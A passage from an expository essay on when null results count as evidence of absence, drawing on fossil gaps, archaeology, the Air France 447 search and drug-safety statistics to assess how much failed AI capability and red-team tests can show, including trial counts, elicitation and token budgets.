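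A single find is strong evidence of presence but not proof, because some apparent finds are false. *Inference from absence* (Wallach 2019) adapts Sober's formula to archaeology, with *q* as the chance that a stray object from another period has got into a site. In Israel's Araba valley, camel bones become common only in layers from the late tenth century BC. Archaeologists found one fragment in a lower layer but kept their date for the arrival of domestic camels, since the fragment could have come from a wild camel or a disturbed layer. In a capability test, a leaked answer or a faulty scoring program can produce a stray success, so a tester who sees one surprising success should read the record of how the model achieved it.

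Wallach also shows that a null result can be strong evidence. People leave many durable objects behind, and one survey in the central Sahara found an average of 75 stone artefacts per square metre. If a careful excavation would detect a trace 80 percent of the time, and *q* is 0.1, finding nothing favours an uninhabited site by nearly 5 to 1. For a single survey on foot, with a detection probability of 0.2, the ratio is only about 1.2 to 1.

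In the early 1930s the archaeologist Judith Marquet-Krause reported that Et-Tell, the supposed site of the biblical city of Ai, held no significant remains from the Middle or Late Bronze Age. This persuaded many scholars that the biblical account of the city's conquest was not historical. A larger excavation 30 years later confirmed the absence.

### Looking and not looking

These calculations apply only if somebody searched. Stephens gives the example of bear tracks around a cabin. A person who never looks outside will see no tracks whether or not a bear has visited, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the lack of sightings is no evidence that a bear stayed away. Similarly, a company that has never checked a drug for harmful side effects has no evidence that the drug is free of them.

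A person can also look carefully and learn nothing. In another version of the example, a friend staying at the cabin covers up any bear tracks, so unmarked snow is equally likely with or without a bear. Similarly, the software fault that kept every command from reaching the practice computer made failure equally likely whether or not the AI had the capability.

Short summaries tend to leave out whether anyone looked. "There is no evidence that the model can do this" is true whether the model failed a demanding test or nobody ran one. Before 2012, "no tetrapods known" was true both of Tournaisian rocks that Smithson had walked over for years and of rocks that no collector had visited.

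A thorough search in one place also leaves other places unsearched. Wallach warns that concluding a region is empty because one site is empty takes a separate inference, which finds elsewhere can overturn. For many years archaeologists argued that people first reached the Americas about 13,500 years ago, partly on the evidence that nothing older had been found at many sites. Discoveries at other sites later strongly challenged that date. A capability test with one set of tools and one style of prompt is like a single site. It may give good evidence about what the model can do with those tools, but less about what it could do with others.

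### Four links in a chain

A search succeeds only if several things go right, so it helps to break the detection probability into parts. For a fossil to be found, the remains must be preserved, the rock must be exposed, and somebody must search it and recognise the bone. Wallach cites David Henige's similar point about history, that someone must witness an event and record it, and that the record must survive until someone finds and understands it.

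Work on other parts of the fossil record shows how individual links fail. Taken at face value, more than 8,000 North American fossils suggest that the number of dinosaur species fell over the nine million years before the asteroid struck. *Dinosaurs' Apparent Decline Prior to Asteroid May Be Due to a Poor Fossil Record* (2025) reports that a team led by Chris Dean of University College London traced this trend mainly to a weakness in the second link, a shortage of exposed, accessible rock from the end of the period.

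Researchers have paid less attention to the fourth link. *Taxonomic identification bias does not drive patterns of abundance and diversity* notes that the features that identify a species may be on bones that rarely survive. It concludes that, for theropod dinosaurs, this bias does not drive the patterns of abundance and diversity, so a link can be imperfect without distorting the overall pattern.

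A capability test has a similar chain.

| What has to happen | Fossil search | Capability test |
|---|---|---|
| A trace forms | The remains are preserved | The task calls on the ability |
| The trace comes within reach | The rock is exposed | The model tries |
| The search goes far enough | Somebody searches the right spot | The budget suffices |
| Somebody identifies the trace | Somebody recognises the bone | The scorer recognises success |

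Suppose the ability is breaking into computer networks. A quiz on the history of network security would not test it, so a skilled intruder might score badly. Even a suitable exercise reveals nothing if the model refuses to attempt it. A model that tries may run out of commands before it succeeds. A model may also capture the flag but add a few words to its answer, and a program that accepts only an exact match will record a failure.

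The detection probability is the product of the four chances, each calculated assuming that the earlier links have held. It therefore cannot be higher than the lowest of the four.

Two of the three explanations for Romer's gap correspond to links in this chain. Poor preservation is a failure of the first link. Collection failure belongs mainly to the third link, as at Burnmouth, where more searching of the same rock produced more bones. It also belongs partly to the fourth, as with the humerus that Donald Baird collected and nobody recognised. The second link covers the effects of mining, which exposed fossils in later Carboniferous rocks but not in Tournaisian ones.

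The researchers who proposed a hostile environment mostly meant that tetrapods had become rare. Rare animals leave fewer remains, which also lowers the detection probability, so a hostile environment belongs on the chain unless it means that there were no animals to find. A searcher therefore has to say how many animals count as "present". An empty search can be strong evidence that tetrapods were not abundant but very weak evidence against there being a few. In the same way, we may learn a good deal from a short test about whether a model can succeed reliably but little about whether it can succeed occasionally.

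Detection is also likely to be hardest when something is new. *Using the Fossil Record to Evaluate Timetree Timescales* explains that fossils are harder to find near the origin of a group, when it has fewer lineages and probably a smaller range. Early members also have fewer of the group's distinguishing features, so incomplete fossils are harder to identify. An AI capability may be similarly hard to detect early on if it first appears on a few tasks and in a form that testers don't expect, but the fossil evidence can't show that AI capabilities follow this pattern.

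Archaeologists who study the human mind have a problem closer to the tester's, because they infer a capacity from what it produces. Many have taken the spread of ornaments and art about 50,000 to 70,000 years ago as a sign that modern thought or language had recently appeared. Stibbard-Hawkes (2025), in *Reconsidering the link between past material culture and cognition*, checked this reasoning against records of nearly everything that three present-day African forager groups make and use. People in all three groups plainly have modern minds, yet they would leave little lasting evidence of symbolic behaviour. They own few objects, perhaps because they move camp often, and few of these contain durable materials. Tools for preparing food and working materials are more likely to survive than symbolic objects.

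This tests the chain on people known to have the capacity. It shows that the first link can be so weak that finding nothing is poor evidence of absence, but not that people 100,000 years ago had the same capacity, since their record would look sparse whether or not they had it.

### Twenty empty sites

Some invented numbers show how the links combine. Suppose that tetrapods lived throughout a region, and that at any one site the chance is 0.5 that their remains were preserved, 0.4 that the right rock is exposed, 0.1 that somebody has searched it properly and 0.8 that the searcher would recognise a bone. Multiplying these gives a detection probability of 0.016, so on average fewer than one site in 60 would yield a find, even though the animals lived at all of them.

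One site without a find has a likelihood ratio of 0.984. For twenty independent sites, the ratio is 0.984 to the twentieth power, or about 0.72. Someone who began with a 50 percent belief that tetrapods were present should lower it only to about 42 percent. Twenty blank sites are therefore weak evidence of absence, even though they may look convincing on a map.

Suppose collectors search properly, which raises the third chance from 0.1 to 0.9. The detection probability at each site rises to 0.144, and the ratio for twenty empty sites falls to about 0.04. The same starting belief of 50 percent drops to about 4 percent.

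Improving a different link would have helped much less. If every searcher recognised every bone but the chance of a proper search stayed at 0.1, the ratio for the twenty sites would fall only from 0.72 to 0.67. Training collectors in anatomy would be a poor use of money while proper searches were so unlikely.

The figure of 0.72 also doesn't distinguish sites that were searched from sites that weren't. If only one site in ten has had a proper search, about two of the twenty have, and the other eighteen are blank because nobody looked. The two searched sites alone give a ratio of about 0.71, nearly the same as all twenty together, so including the unsearched sites makes the search look more thorough without adding evidence.

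The same numbers could describe twenty cybersecurity tasks with a very small budget. If each task has a 0.1 chance of giving a capable and willing model enough attempts, twenty failures should barely change the tester's estimate of whether the model has the capability. This calculation also assumes that the tasks fail independently, but they won't if they share an inadequate budget.

### When the detection probability is a matter of opinion

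The numbers in the last example were made up, and Strevens objects that real ones may not be much better. Everyone can agree that a search will find no fossil of an animal that never existed. The chance that the search missed an animal that did exist depends on where the animal lived, how it died and what happened to the rock, and researchers can reasonably disagree about all of these. They will agree that the null result counts against the animal's existence, but not by how much, so they can't decide whether to conclude that it probably never existed or that they haven't looked hard enough. On this view, a null result gives a researcher some personal reason to doubt, but not the objective evidence that science needs.

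Strevens offers this as an interpretation of the slogan and does not fully endorse it. It would mean that a fruitless search counts as scientific evidence of absence only if it covered every possible place, which he concedes may "go a little too far". Strevens also treats objectivity as a matter of degree, and Wallach argues that archaeology can do well by that measure. In a systematic excavation of a long-inhabited site, archaeologists have few plausible ways to explain finding nothing other than absence, so most will agree that the result is strong evidence.

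The search for Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, shows what can happen when this figure is wrong. Two ships listened for the beacons on its flight recorders for 31 days and heard nothing, and the next search went to an area the ships had not covered. The wreck was in an area they had already passed over. Stone (2014), in *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper*, says that the ships would very probably have detected the beacons if the beacons had been working properly.

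Searchers found the wreck in 2011, after a one-week search guided by a new probability map. Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) describe the method in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*. For each possible location, they multiplied the earlier probability that the wreck was there by the chance that past searches would have missed it, then rescaled the results to add up to 1. They acknowledge that searchers must often rely on subjective estimates of how well their sensors work, because nobody has tested the sensors on the object they are looking for. The method makes these estimates explicit, so other people can dispute them.

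Stone later wrote that the team should have treated the location of the wreck and the failure of the beacons as two linked unknowns. A tester can do the same with a model's ability and the soundness of the test. Suppose a model has a 50 percent chance of having some ability, and the test has a 75 percent chance of being sound. A sound test would detect the ability in 90 percent of the models that have it, and a faulty test would never detect it. After a null result, the chance that the model has the ability falls to about 25 percent, while the chance that the test is faulty rises from 25 to about 38 percent. A tester who assumed that the test was sound would put the chance of the ability at about 9 percent.

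A tester who can't defend a single figure for the detection probability can give a range. If the estimates run from 0.1 to 0.3, the likelihood ratio is between 0.9 and 0.7, and everyone can agree that the null result is weak evidence. If they run from 0.1 to 0.95, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.9 to 0.05. The result then gives an outsider little reason to change their mind, and the tester would do better to narrow the range than to argue about the result.

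Repeated searches can sometimes help researchers estimate how often they miss what they are looking for. *Shifting Heights?*, a study of how the range of Alpine marmots changed over 40 years, notes that researchers need at least two surveys within a period to estimate how often they miss marmots that are there. If they see marmots at a site on one visit but not on the other, they know they missed them on the other visit. This works only if they see marmots on some visits. If an AI model fails every attempt at a test, repetition alone can't show whether the model lacks the ability or the test always misses it. The tester then needs outside information, such as the result of the same test on a model known to have the ability.

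Brewer raises a different objection: researchers can have good reason to treat absence as evidence even when they would not expect to find anything. Brewer's example is the debate over when plate tectonics began. Many geologists think certain rocks, such as blueschist, form only where plates move, and these rocks are missing from the record before about a billion years ago. The geologist Robert Stern infers that plates did not move as they do now for much of that earlier time. Critics reply that the rocks may have formed and then eroded, or that a hotter Earth may have destroyed them. Stern's inference gives both sides specific assumptions to test, and Brewer argues that it becomes stronger if geologists investigate and rule out the other explanations.

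One of Stern's assumptions is that if rocks from before and after a period preserved the evidence well, rocks from the period itself should have too. Romer's gap is a reason not to rely on this. Collectors had good tetrapod fossils from both sides of the gap, but the rocks in between had formed in different conditions.

In a shorter essay, Brewer accepts that a hypothesis may be worth pursuing even if it is probably false, and does not reject the view that the strength of absence as evidence depends on the detection probability. So the objection is more about what to investigate than what to believe. A tester who can't estimate the detection probability may reasonably adopt "the model can't do this" as a working assumption, list other possible explanations for the failures, and test those next. Using a null result this way does little harm if the assumption is wrong, but it doesn't justify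 telling anyone else that the ability is absent until the other explanations have failed.

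## How much a run of clean trials can show

A model's failures may be bad luck. If a model captures a flag once in fifty attempts on average, a tester who stops at ten will probably miss the ability. More attempts make a miss less likely, and simple formulas give the number needed, but they all assume that each attempt had some chance of succeeding.

### The rule of three

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues wrote for surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications from new keyhole operations. They noted that if a complication has not occurred in *n* patients, its true rate could still be as high as 3/*n*. After 100 trouble-free operations, up to 3 percent of future patients might have the complication.

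If the trials are independent and each has probability *p* of success, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a run would happen only 5 percent of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For 100 trials, the exact bound is 2.95 percent and the approximation gives 3 percent. For ten trials, the exact bound is 26 percent and the approximation gives 30 percent, so Eypasch and colleagues recommend the approximation only for more than 30 patients.

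If a model fails 100 independent attempts at a task, the 95 percent upper bound on its success rate is about 3 percent. If its true success rate is that high, an attacker who also makes 100 attempts has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. This follows from the definition of the bound and holds for any number of trials. A clean run therefore does little to rule out success by an attacker who can try as often as the tester did.

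According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require the same rule for setting an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that nobody in a trial experienced. The limit can be far above the true risk, because a small trial gives a high limit even if the drug never causes the side effect.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reads "no serious adverse effects were seen" to ask how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked. The rule of three accounts only for the number of patients, so the limit it gives means nothing if nobody checked for the side effect.

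### The same calculation for fossils

Palaeontologists have a similar problem when they estimate how long a group survived after its last known fossil. The last fossil that anyone finds is very unlikely to come from the last animal. Strauss and Sadler (1989), in *Classical Confidence Intervals and Bayesian Probability Estimates*, calculated how far the true range might extend beyond it:

extension = *R*[(1 − *C*)^(−1/(*H* − 1)) − 1]

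*R* is the observed range, in metres of rock or in years, *H* is the number of levels that contain the fossil, and *C* is the chosen confidence. At 95 percent confidence, the extension is 19 times the observed range with two levels, 3.47 times with three, and 0.39 times with ten. If the finds span 10 metres, the group may continue for another 35 metres with three levels, or about 4 metres with ten.

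Gingerich and Uhen derive the formula in *Classical Confidence Intervals for Temporal Ranges*. One find marks the far end of the observed range. If the true range is longer, each of the other *H* − 1 finds could have fallen in the extra part, but none did. The chance of that is the observed range divided by the true range, raised to the power *H* − 1. Setting this chance equal to 5 percent gives the formula.

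This is the equation behind the rule of three, with *H* − 1 in place of the number of trials and the unseen share of the true range in place of the success rate. With three levels, up to 78 percent of the true range could be unseen, and with ten levels, up to 28 percent.

The formula assumes that finds are scattered at random through the range, at a constant average density. Strauss and Sadler illustrated it with ammonites, extinct shelled relatives of squid, from Seymour Island in Antarctica. The assumption was reasonable there because the rock is uniform and the frozen ground kept collectors to the surface. One species had eight finds spread over 112 metres, so it could have continued for another 60 metres. When Sadler later mapped the rocks near the top of the sequence, he found ammonites above their previous limits.

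If finds become rarer towards the end of the range, the interval will be too short. Solow (2003), in *Estimation of stratigraphic ranges when fossil finds are not randomly distributed*, warns that a 95 percent interval may then contain the true endpoint much less than 95 percent of the time. *Using the Fossil Record to Evaluate Timetree Timescales* gives the example of *Mellita*, a sand dollar with at least ten fossil sites on the Atlantic coastal plain of the United States. Its oldest fossils there are about 4 million years old, and by the simple formula it originated no earlier than about 5 million years ago. But some of the older rock is missing, and some formed from mud, where *Mellita* doesn't live. Allowing for both moves the limit back to about 10 million years ago.

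Sansom, Randle and Donoghue (2015), in *Discriminating signal from noise in the fossil record of early vertebrates*, made a similar correction for early jawless fish. Fossils of several groups are scarcer in periods of high sea level, so they let the chance of a find vary with sea level. The 99 percent intervals for three groups grew from 9 to 20 million years, from 12 to 21, and from 4 to 17. A fourth group's interval stayed at 2 million years, so uneven preservation does not always matter.

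Romer's gap would have misled anyone who used the simple formula. A palaeontologist could have counted the finds of a Devonian tetrapod, calculated a short extension to its known range and concluded that the animal had died out before the Tournaisian. The calculation would have assumed that collectors had searched Tournaisian and Devonian rocks equally thoroughly, but hardly anyone had searched the Tournaisian ones.

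A palaeontologist using the formula has at least some finds, which show that the collecting method works on that kind of fossil in some of the rocks, but a tester whose model has failed every trial has no similar evidence that the test can detect the capability.

### What a clean benchmark is worth

An upper bound gives the highest rate consistent with the result. A tester may also want to know how far the result should shift belief between two particular rates. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates this for red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful output. Most of these tests measure a model's tendency to produce such output, but the arithmetic is the same for successes on a capability test.

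Kaur compares a higher harm rate with a lower one, usually half as large. The likelihood ratio of a clean sheet, meaning no harmful outputs in *n* prompts, is

[(1 − higher rate) / (1 − lower rate)]ⁿ

AdvBench, a widely used public benchmark, has 520 prompts. A model that produces harmful output once in 1,000 prompts would have a 59 percent chance of producing none on AdvBench, and a model with half that rate would have a 77 percent chance. Dividing the first chance by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 0.77, so after a clean run, a tester who had thought the two rates equally likely should lower the probability of the higher one only from 50 to about 44 percent.

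The same benchmark is much more useful for more common harms. If the two possible rates are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the likelihood ratio after a clean run is about 0.07, and the probability of the higher rate falls from 50 to about 7 percent. Kaur therefore rejects the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. Testing for a harm that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many prompts.

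| Higher rate, compared with half of it | Clean prompts for a ratio of 0.5 | For 0.1 | For 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

Which column to use depends on how bad a mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the two rates start out equally likely, Kaur's rule requires a ratio of 0.01. The largest of the eight test sets in the audit has 2,100 prompts, which is enough to reach that ratio for a harm that occurs once in 100 prompts but far too few for one that occurs once in 1,000. Kaur takes 100,000 prompts as a practical limit, and within that limit no benchmark could reach even a ratio of 0.5 for a harm that occurs once in 100,000 prompts. The paper does not claim that any particular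 harm is this rare, because the real rates are mostly unmeasured.

Kaur also compares a clean sheet with a single failure, meaning exactly one harmful output. For 520 prompts, the two are equally strong evidence when the higher rate is about 1.33 in 1,000. Below that rate, the single failure is stronger evidence. At 1 in 1,000, for instance, its likelihood ratio is 1.54, which is proportionally further from 1 than the clean sheet's 0.77. Above 1.33 in 1,000, the clean sheet is stronger, because it would be surprising to see no harmful outputs at such a rate.

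When the higher of the two rates is 1 in 100, Kaur finds that a clean run carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one failure. A model with that rate should produce about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts, and a model with half the rate between two and three. A single failure is fewer than either, so it also favours the lower rate. Kaur notes that it does so whenever the higher rate is above about 2.67 in 1,000. The comparison at 1 in 100 is therefore between two reassuring results, and doesn't mean that good news outweighs bad.

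The crossing point also applies only to questions about how often something happens. Kaur agrees that one reproduced success outweighs a run of clean trials when the question is whether a model can produce an output at all. For a dangerous capability, this is often the more important question, since an attacker may need only one success.

### Better tests or more prompts

A tester can also get more evidence by using a better method. Kaur describes a method by its chance of succeeding on a higher-risk model and its chance of succeeding on a lower-risk one. Suppose a skilled red-teamer's campaign would succeed against 90 percent of higher-risk models and 10 percent of lower-risk ones. One failed campaign would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. At harm rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to match that.

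If the campaign would succeed against 90 percent of risky models and 85 percent of safer ones, five failed campaigns are slightly weaker evidence than that single one. If it would succeed equally often against both, failed campaigns provide no evidence, however many the red-teamer runs. These percentages are invented to illustrate why a high attack success rate does not by itself make a method's null results informative.

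The strength of a null result depends on how often models with the ability fail the test compared with models without it. Suppose a cybersecurity exercise is so easy that 85 percent of models without the dangerous ability pass it, as do 99 percent of models with it. A failure then has a likelihood ratio of 0.01/0.15, or about 0.07, which is strong evidence that the model lacks the ability, as with the easy written exam.

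Testers have to be careful about what they count as a trial. If an expert sends a model 100 messages and adapts each one to the last reply, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. Benchmark prompts are often less independent than they look because their writers tend to produce many versions of the same template. If 520 prompts come in groups of 25 and results within each group correlate at 0.1, they carry about as much information as 153 independent prompts.

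Published results often leave out what a reader needs to make this correction. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. The testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses, so a reader can't calculate the rate per response.

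### Claims of inability with too few trials

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, applies similar reasoning to capability tests. The tester chooses a threshold, such as a 1 percent success rate, and then checks whether the results show that the model's true rate is below it. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied this method to published evaluations and found that several widely cited reports of missing capabilities were underpowered for the thresholds their policy claims implied. An underpowered test has too few trials to have a good chance of supporting the claim even when the claim is true.

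A model with a 1 percent success rate would fail all of 100 independent trials about 37 percent of the time. So even if a model fails all 100, a tester can't rule out a 1 percent rate with 95 percent confidence. Ruling it out at that confidence level takes 299 trials without a success.

Testing for several abilities requires more clean trials for each one, because every test is another chance to clear a model wrongly. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi adapt standard corrections for this. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. For ten abilities, a permitted error rate of 5 percent becomes 0.5 percent for each, and the number of clean trials needed per ability at the 1 percent threshold rises from 299 to 528.

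They also propose sequential testing, in which the tester checks the evidence after each trial and stops once it is strong enough in either direction. When the capability is absent, this takes up to 40 percent fewer trials on average.

### When every trial shares a flaw

More trials help only if the test can reveal the ability. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a model has some ability and a 40 percent chance that the setup is adequate to reveal it. A capable model would succeed on 5 percent of trials with an adequate setup and on none with an inadequate one, such as a setup that lacks a tool the task requires. The tester runs 100 trials, and the model fails them all.

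A capable model would fail all 100 trials with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, if the setup is adequate, and with certainty if it is not. Its overall chance of failing them all is therefore 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.006, or about 0.602. A model without the ability would always fail them all, so the updated probability that the model has the ability is 0.602/1.602, or about 0.376.

With more trials, the 0.006 would shrink toward zero but the 0.6 would stay the same, so the probability can never fall below 0.6/1.6, or 37.5 percent. The first 100 trials already bring it close to that limit. A tester who assumed that the setup was adequate would have put the probability at 0.6 percent after those trials.

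The table gives the probability that the model has the ability after different numbers of clean trials, starting from 50 percent.

| Clean trials | Setup certainly adequate | 80 percent chance it is adequate | 40 percent chance it is adequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 26% | 33% | 43% |
| 50 | 7% | 21% | 39% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 17% | 37.6% |
| 1,000 | Almost 0% | 16.7% | 37.5% |

Twenty clean trials of a setup with an 80 percent chance of being adequate lower the probability that the model has the ability more than any number of clean trials of a setup with a 40 percent chance. To lower that probability from 50 percent to 5 percent, the tester would have to be about 95 percent sure that the setup was adequate. That confidence has to come from evidence other than the clean trials, such as testing the setup on a model known to have the ability.

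The rule of three would give this tester an upper bound of 3 percent on the model's success rate. That bound is correct for the current setup, but the rate could be much higher with the missing tool. The ships listening for the beacons of Air France Flight 447 faced the same limit, since more listening would not have picked up a beacon that had stopped transmitting.

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found a similar effect in police line-ups. They assumed that one line-up in 100 is so biased that 90 percent of witnesses pick the suspect, guilty or not. If the suspect starts with a 50 percent chance of being guilty, no number of unanimous witnesses can then raise that chance to 95 percent. Beyond a certain point, each further witness who agrees makes guilt *less* likely. Witnesses in a fair line-up miss the real culprit about half the time, so a long run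 of agreement suggests that the line-up was biased.

In the capability example, extra clean trials stop helping but never reverse the conclusion, because a model without the ability is expected to fail every time. They can reverse it if an incapable model would sometimes succeed by luck. A model that guesses on a 100-question quiz with four options per question should get about 25 right. If it gets every question wrong, the tester should suspect a cause other than ignorance, such as a faulty answer key.

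A large set of tests can still miss a dangerous ability if they all cover its easier forms. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, arrange dangerous abilities on a scale of severity and let the sensitivity of testing vary along it. In their model, the chance of missing that an AI system has crossed a danger threshold is *e*^(−*A*), where *A* is the total sensitivity of the tests between the threshold and the system's true level. If *A* is 3, the chance of a miss is about 5 percent. If no test covers that part of the scale, *A* is zero and a miss is certain, no matter how many tests cover the levels below. They therefore treat the highest level detected as a lower bound on how dangerous the system is.

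### A null result from a biology laboratory

The largest published laboratory trial of whether AI helps beginners do biology ended in a null result and illustrates these limits. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. The trial measured how much AI models helped people, so it isn't strictly a capability evaluation, but the same statistics apply.

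The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Both groups first had the same four-hour introduction to AI models. The participants then worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, without instruction in the techniques. Their five tasks together modelled the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The models ran without their usual safety classifiers, so refusals by those classifiers could not explain a poor result. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

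The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95 percent confidence interval for that ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial therefore can't rule out that AI cut the completion rate by about three-quarters, or that it raised the rate to about 17 percent.

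The interval is so wide because few people finished. Hong and colleagues planned for completion rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. They calculate that, at the rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

Those figures give a rough likelihood ratio. The trial would have found no significant difference 64 percent of the time if AI had doubled the odds, and about 95 percent of the time if AI had no effect. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 0.67 for a doubling, which is weak evidence against it, and about 0.28 for a tripling. The actual counts are somewhat stronger evidence against a large benefit than these ratios suggest, because the AI group did slightly worse.

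Other measures from the trial suggest that AI helped a little. In the cell culture task, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They later pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They devised this pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison, but it makes a very large benefit on a typical task look unlikely.

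Earlier laboratory trials could show even less. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares studies of whether AI helps people with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear tasks, lists one trial with eight participants and another with ten. The trial with ten had five people working with AI and five without. Even if nobody without AI had succeeded, at least four of the five with AI would have had to succeed for the difference to be significant at the usual 5 percent level.

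Nine people finished in Hong and colleagues' trial, so the tasks were possible in the time allowed and the assessors could recognise success. This rules out the worst kind of shared flaw. But everyone in the AI group had the same short training and kind of interface. If those conditions kept beginners from getting good help from the models, recruiting another thousand people would have narrowed the interval around the same disappointing result.

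The result also depends on the models available at the time. When the trial began in June 2025, participants had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, among others. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 arrived only in August, the last month. Developers have since released much stronger models, and Hong and colleagues mention newer biology tools that make fewer of the errors that held participants back, such as proposing the wrong DNA sequences. They caution against using their result to estimate the worst that frontier models could do. Even a larger sample would not have shown what beginners could do with the models of late 2026.

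Even for models of that period, the result depends on the task. In the study *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), beginners answered difficult biology problems on a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). This doesn't contradict the laboratory trial, since a person can get a written answer right and still be unable to keep cells alive. The models working alone often scored higher than the beginners using them, so the beginners were not making full use of the models.

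## How far elicitation changes what a test finds

Like the beginners in Zhang's study, testers can fail to draw out everything a model can do. According to Apollo Research's *The Evals Gap* (2024), testers had no principled way to quantify "how hard we tried" and could not put an upper limit on a model's abilities. Some tests were also faulty. A significant number of the problems in SWE-bench, a popular programming benchmark, were underspecified or impossible to solve.

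METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, had made an early attempt to measure the shortfall by giving 195 moderately easy tasks to agents built on GPT-4 (METR, 2024). An agent is a model that works in repeated steps, for example by running a command, reading the result and choosing the next command. With a simple agent program, the raw version of GPT-4 succeeded about 5 percent of the time. The version OpenAI had trained to follow instructions succeeded about 30 percent of the time, a gain comparable to the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR then improved the prompts and tools and had a second model pick the best of eight possible actions at each step. These changes raised the score to 38 percent, but the increase was too small to be statistically significant.

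METR tentatively concluded that testers can't easily improve performance much once a developer has trained a model competently, though it expected substantial room for improvement to remain. Lowering performance was much easier. Two publicly available agent programs scored noticeably worse than METR's simplest one when using the same model. Researchers have since measured several parts of elicitation separately, on models that can work for far longer than GPT-4 could.

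### A larger computing budget

Language models read and write in tokens, short pieces of text that are often parts of words. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model uses tokens to read the result of each command, reason about it and write the next one. Testers cap the total to keep costs down, so a run may end when the model is one command away from the flag.

The cap on tokens used to matter little. Older models lost track of what they had done or couldn't recover from mistakes, so longer runs mostly cost more without improving the result. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that this had changed with models released from about November 2025. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests it ran alongside Irregular, which also evaluates models' cyber skills. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and models solved about 8 percent of its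 tasks only after the budget rose above 10 million. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same amount.

A run at the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. That is cheap for one attempt, but a tester needs to make several attempts at each of many tasks.

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and might succeed 30 percent of the time with 50 million. Ten independent failures at the smaller budget would be weak evidence that the model lacks the ability, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.60. At the larger budget the ratio would be about 0.03, which is much stronger evidence.

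McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured the effect across subjects. They tested six models, three generations each from Anthropic and OpenAI, on five benchmarks, and added earlier AISI results from two cybersecurity tests. The data cover 12 models and seven benchmarks, with budgets of 5 to 100 million tokens per run. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when a run grew too long, the software replaced the older part with a summary written by the model, a method called context compaction. On the five main benchmarks, a model could also submit up to 999 answers in one run.

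| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Larger budget | Gain from larger budget | Gain from resubmitting | Gain from splitting the larger budget into ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 | 18.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 | 6.3 |
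| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 | 2.8 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 | 28.3 |

The gains are averages across models, in percentage points except for HealthBench's first figure, which uses that benchmark's own scale. They overlap, so they can't be added together. The gains in the first column varied widely between models. The FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems, so its 11.7-point gain amounts to fewer than two problems.

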